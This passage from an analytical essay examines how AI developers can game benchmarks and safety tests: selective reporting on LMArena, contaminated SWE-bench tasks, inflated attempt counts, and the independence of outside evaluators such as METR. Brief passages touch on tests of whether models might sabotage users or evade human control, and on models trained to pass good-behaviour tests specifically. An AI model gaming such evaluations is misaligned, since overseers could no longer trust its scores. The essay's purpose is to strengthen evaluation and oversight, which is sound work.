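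A rough calculation supports LMArena's position on the effect of luck. The margins of error in the experiment were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of roughly 11. The best of 27 identical copies would score about two standard errors, or 22 points, too high. With three times as many votes, the excess would fall to about 13 points. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require real differences in how much visitors liked the versions.

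LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. The new votes would dilute the lucky ones, and counting only votes cast after release would remove them. The software developer Simon Willison criticized the company's first response on different grounds, arguing that hiding the other scores encourages developers to game the ranking and deprives the public of useful information about how well they are doing. A list of Meta's 27 scores would show readers what Meta had left out, as a forecaster's list of annulled questions does.

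LMArena denied giving large companies special treatment. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories and inferred that only some developers knew about the option. Even if the policy was open to everyone, it could still mostly help companies with many versions to test. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. LMArena's business depends on people trusting its ranking, and several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which has models in that ranking. The paper discloses Cohere's involvement.

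Popular developers also gain training data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. The objection is fair, but the experiment still gives developers a good reason to want the data.

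The voters can be poor judges too. Surge AI, the company whose staff judged the pictures in Scott Alexander's bet, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, voters preferred an answer containing an invented fact about *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI sells professional evaluation, so it benefits from this conclusion. The 52% also includes both errors of fact and differences in taste, and on taste an ordinary visitor's vote may be as good as an expert's.

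### Faulty tests and leaked answers

When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in early 2026, its staff selected 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material problems in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct repairs. One set of tests required a function with a specific name that the task description never mentioned. Kalshi's rules for its student-debt market were too narrow in a similar way. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests were too wide. One task described a single fault in a mathematics program, but its tests covered three.

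The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and passed everything else would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time, 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. This may be because it had been trained on the answers. In one case, the tests required a setting that the task didn't clearly specify, and the model recalled the setting's name from a later version of the software.

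OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from three companies about the tasks. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some original repairs or task descriptions. This contamination makes the benchmark a weaker measure of programming skill, but the advantage wasn't limited to the test owner's models.

The audit has the same weakness as a forecaster's review that looks for flaws only among the misses. OpenAI didn't audit the tasks that models passed, which would include most of the faulty tests that accept bad repairs. Deleting the 82 faulty tasks would have raised the score of a model that passed 400 of 500 from 80% to 96% if it had failed all 82, or to 88% if it had passed 31 of them.

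OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which seemed to suffer less from contamination, but it didn't rescore anyone's model in this way. It also published evidence against its own earlier review and its own model, which makes self-interest a less convincing explanation. Still, developers had been quoting scores on the flawed tasks for 18 months, and nobody outside OpenAI could force it to correct or withdraw them. A company can also drop a benchmark once a rival leads it, and can nearly always justify the decision by auditing the benchmark and finding some flaw.

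### The same model under different conditions

Developers can raise a score without changing any task or answer. A model that solves each task half the time scores 50% with one attempt per task, but 94% with four attempts if any success counts. Developers can honestly report either figure if they state the number of attempts, but comparing one company's 94% with another's 50% would be misleading.

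OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, but when Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025, it solved about 10% of the problems. OpenAI had used a lot of computing power for its test and later released a different version of the model, and Epoch AI used a newer set of problems, so the difference doesn't prove that OpenAI graded its model falsely. But a customer who bought access to o3 because of the 25% figure would not have received a model that scored 25% in ordinary use.

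Meta may have gone further by submitting a model that the public couldn't get. The article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* recounts that Meta's Maverick model reached second place on Chatbot Arena in April 2025, which surprised users who found it worse than lower-ranked models. A likely explanation is that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", in which case even sincere votes would not have measured the model that people were using.

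### Developers who publish their own defeats

Amazon's new model, Ergo, passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). In 2025, OpenAI published the first results of GDPval, its test of professional work from many occupations, and a rival model also came out ahead, with Claude Opus 4.1 scoring above OpenAI's GPT-5.

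These results are good evidence that the grading was not heavily biased. If Amazon had been willing to mark answers falsely in Ergo's favour, it would probably not have left Ergo 20 points behind. A smaller bias is possible, since the gap might have been 25 points under fair grading, but the results give no reason to suspect one.

A developer's loss on its own benchmark is much weaker evidence of fair task selection than of fair grading, because the developer may still have chosen tasks that made the defeat smaller. Suppose model A passes 80% of web-design tasks and 40% of database tasks, while model B passes 60% and 70%. If three-quarters of the benchmark is web design and the rest is databases, A wins by 70% to 62.5%. If those proportions are reversed, B wins by 67.5% to 50%. A developer can therefore change the winner by choosing the tasks, even if it marks every answer correctly.

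Amazon also had something to gain from publishing the defeat. Ergo cost a tenth as much as Claude Opus 5.5, so by the published figures each successful task cost roughly an eighth as much. A test that compares both cost and success is good publicity for a company selling a cheap model, even if the model succeeds less often. OpenAI benefits from any convincing evidence that AI can do paid work. Companies can also run tests and never publish them, so the published defeats may not be typical.

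### Safety tests, where finding little is good for business

When a developer tests whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon or evade human control, it usually wants a low score, because a high one could delay a release or require expensive safeguards. Even if it grades every answer correctly, the developer can get a low score by testing less thoroughly. If a model completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, ten attempts have an 18% chance of including a success, and 200 attempts have a 98% chance.

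When a company's tests miss a danger, there is also no obvious loser. People who might be harmed later don't know which tests the company skipped, so outside evaluators have to look for problems on their behalf. As of late 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, does much of this work. According to METR (2025), it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before the model's release in November 2025. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of risks from AI agents inside their companies, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

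In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six of them were working in Anthropic's offices and using its equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentions early talks with several more. Accenture's work will include testing models and their safeguards and trying to provoke harmful behaviour.

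Access hasn't stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. In a review of the company's report on the risks of automated AI research, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used its models, and METR considered the sample too small and the questions poorly designed. In an earlier, milder review, METR (2026) found the evidence generally clear in a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer. These reviews are evidence that METR doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes, but they can't show how much harsher a reviewer with no connection to Anthropic would have been.

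Readers could check much less in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Such evidence, like an ambiguous forecasting question, leaves the most room for an evaluator's sympathies to affect the conclusion.

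### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The rule is sensible, but Anthropic wrote it and also decides who meets it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what evaluators working inside a developer should see or how they should report it. There is also no settled way to pay for such work.

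Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer, even if it owns none of that developer's shares. This is a conflict of interest, though it isn't evidence that any of Accenture's findings will be biased.

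METR's ties to AI companies are more personal. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time.

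Such ties deserve attention because the professional auditors in the earlier experiment were somewhat more lenient when they merely imagined that a company had hired them. But people who understand frontier models well enough to test them have often worked or trained with people at the companies that build them. Excluding everyone with friends at an AI company might leave few capable evaluators.

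Independence also can't make up for weak methods. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about both the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests specifically, so an honest outsider using the same tests could be as wrong as the developer.

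### Amodei's proposal for outside testing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law that would take some of these decisions away from developers. On 30 November 2026, he set out five principles for legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators based inside companies (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Stanton (2026) gives the details in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

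Government agencies, or organisations they license, would have to test frontier models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could stop a company from training a dangerous model, using it internally or releasing it. A defined administrative process would limit arbitrary decisions. All frontier companies would have to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that did not regulate itself could endanger the public.

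Under this proposal, a developer would no longer make the final judgment on its own safety tests. The proposal would also meet one of Gyges's objections, since a company couldn't withdraw access that the law required. The results would still depend heavily on who chooses the tester. Suppose each licensed organisation independently has an 80% chance of objecting to a borderline model. A developer that could hire three and submit only the most favourable report would have a 49% chance of approval, compared with 20% if it had to accept the first report. Having the regulator assign the tester, or requiring companies to submit every report, would prevent this.

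Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto any such law. Cohen also stressed the need for AI expertise independent of AI companies, which the licensed testers would have to find.

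Some criticism of Amodei's earlier essay, from September, also applies to the new one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. A leading company may benefit from rules that make it harder for others to catch up. In November, Amodei moved further from self-regulation, but he was still proposing what the tests should cover while heading a company subject to them. In forecasting terms, he would give up the role of resolver but still try to influence the criteria. Legislators can guard against that by taking advice from people with no stake in a frontier company, and the proposal's merits don't depend on who made it.

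### Safeguards from forecasting

Several of forecasting's safeguards could work for benchmarks, but most of the evidence for them is indirect.

| Safeguard | How it would apply to a benchmark | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fix criteria before results | Announce the tasks, scoring rule, number of attempts and model version before testing | Not measured in the cases above |
| Keep annulled questions on the record | Publish the score of every version tested | Estimated gain from hiding them: about 11 points for luck alone (LMArena), or 50–100 in Singh and colleagues' simulations |
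| Hold some items back | Keep some answers from every developer | Epoch AI planned a comparison on 50 problems; its statement came before any result |
| Use blind or outside graders | Hide which model wrote each answer, or have outsiders mark it | Indirect: outsiders graded Kurzweil's predictions lower than he did, but from different lists |
| Publish the reasoning | Release transcripts of the model's work | Not measured, though a transcript helped to expose GPT-5.2's prior knowledge |
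| Allow appeals | Let rivals challenge a task or a mark before an outside panel | Not measured in the cases above |
| Disclose stakes | State who paid, who owns the tasks and who has seen the answers | Indirect: warning mock litigants about bias did not reduce it |

Publishing transcripts conflicts with keeping tasks secret, because a transcript usually reveals the task and other models may then learn it in training. A benchmark's owner could keep the current tasks secret for a year, then publish them with all transcripts and replace them with new ones. Outsiders could then check old scores without spoiling the next test. The new tasks would differ in difficulty, so the owner would have to run some older models on both sets to keep the scores comparable.

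A developer could let people appeal against benchmark tasks fairly cheaply. Kalshi pays users who find flaws in a contract before trading opens, and a developer could pay people who find flaws in its tasks before it announces any scores. Rivals would have a strong reason to look for unfair tasks. They would also object to fair ones that their models fail, so somebody outside the companies would have to decide which objections are valid.

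Disclosure takes almost no effort and would have spared Epoch AI much of the criticism it received. It lets readers discount a score, just as they can discount Cohere's criticism of LMArena, but it doesn't make the score more accurate. The mock lawsuit suggests that developers shouldn't expect a conflict-of-interest statement to make their own graders impartial.

Blind grading would be easy to test on benchmarks where people mark written answers. A developer could hide the model's name on a randomly chosen half of the answers and show it on the other half. If its graders passed its own model more often when they saw the name, but didn't do the same for rivals, the difference would measure their bias. With pass rates near 50%, the developer would need about 1,600 answers in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points.
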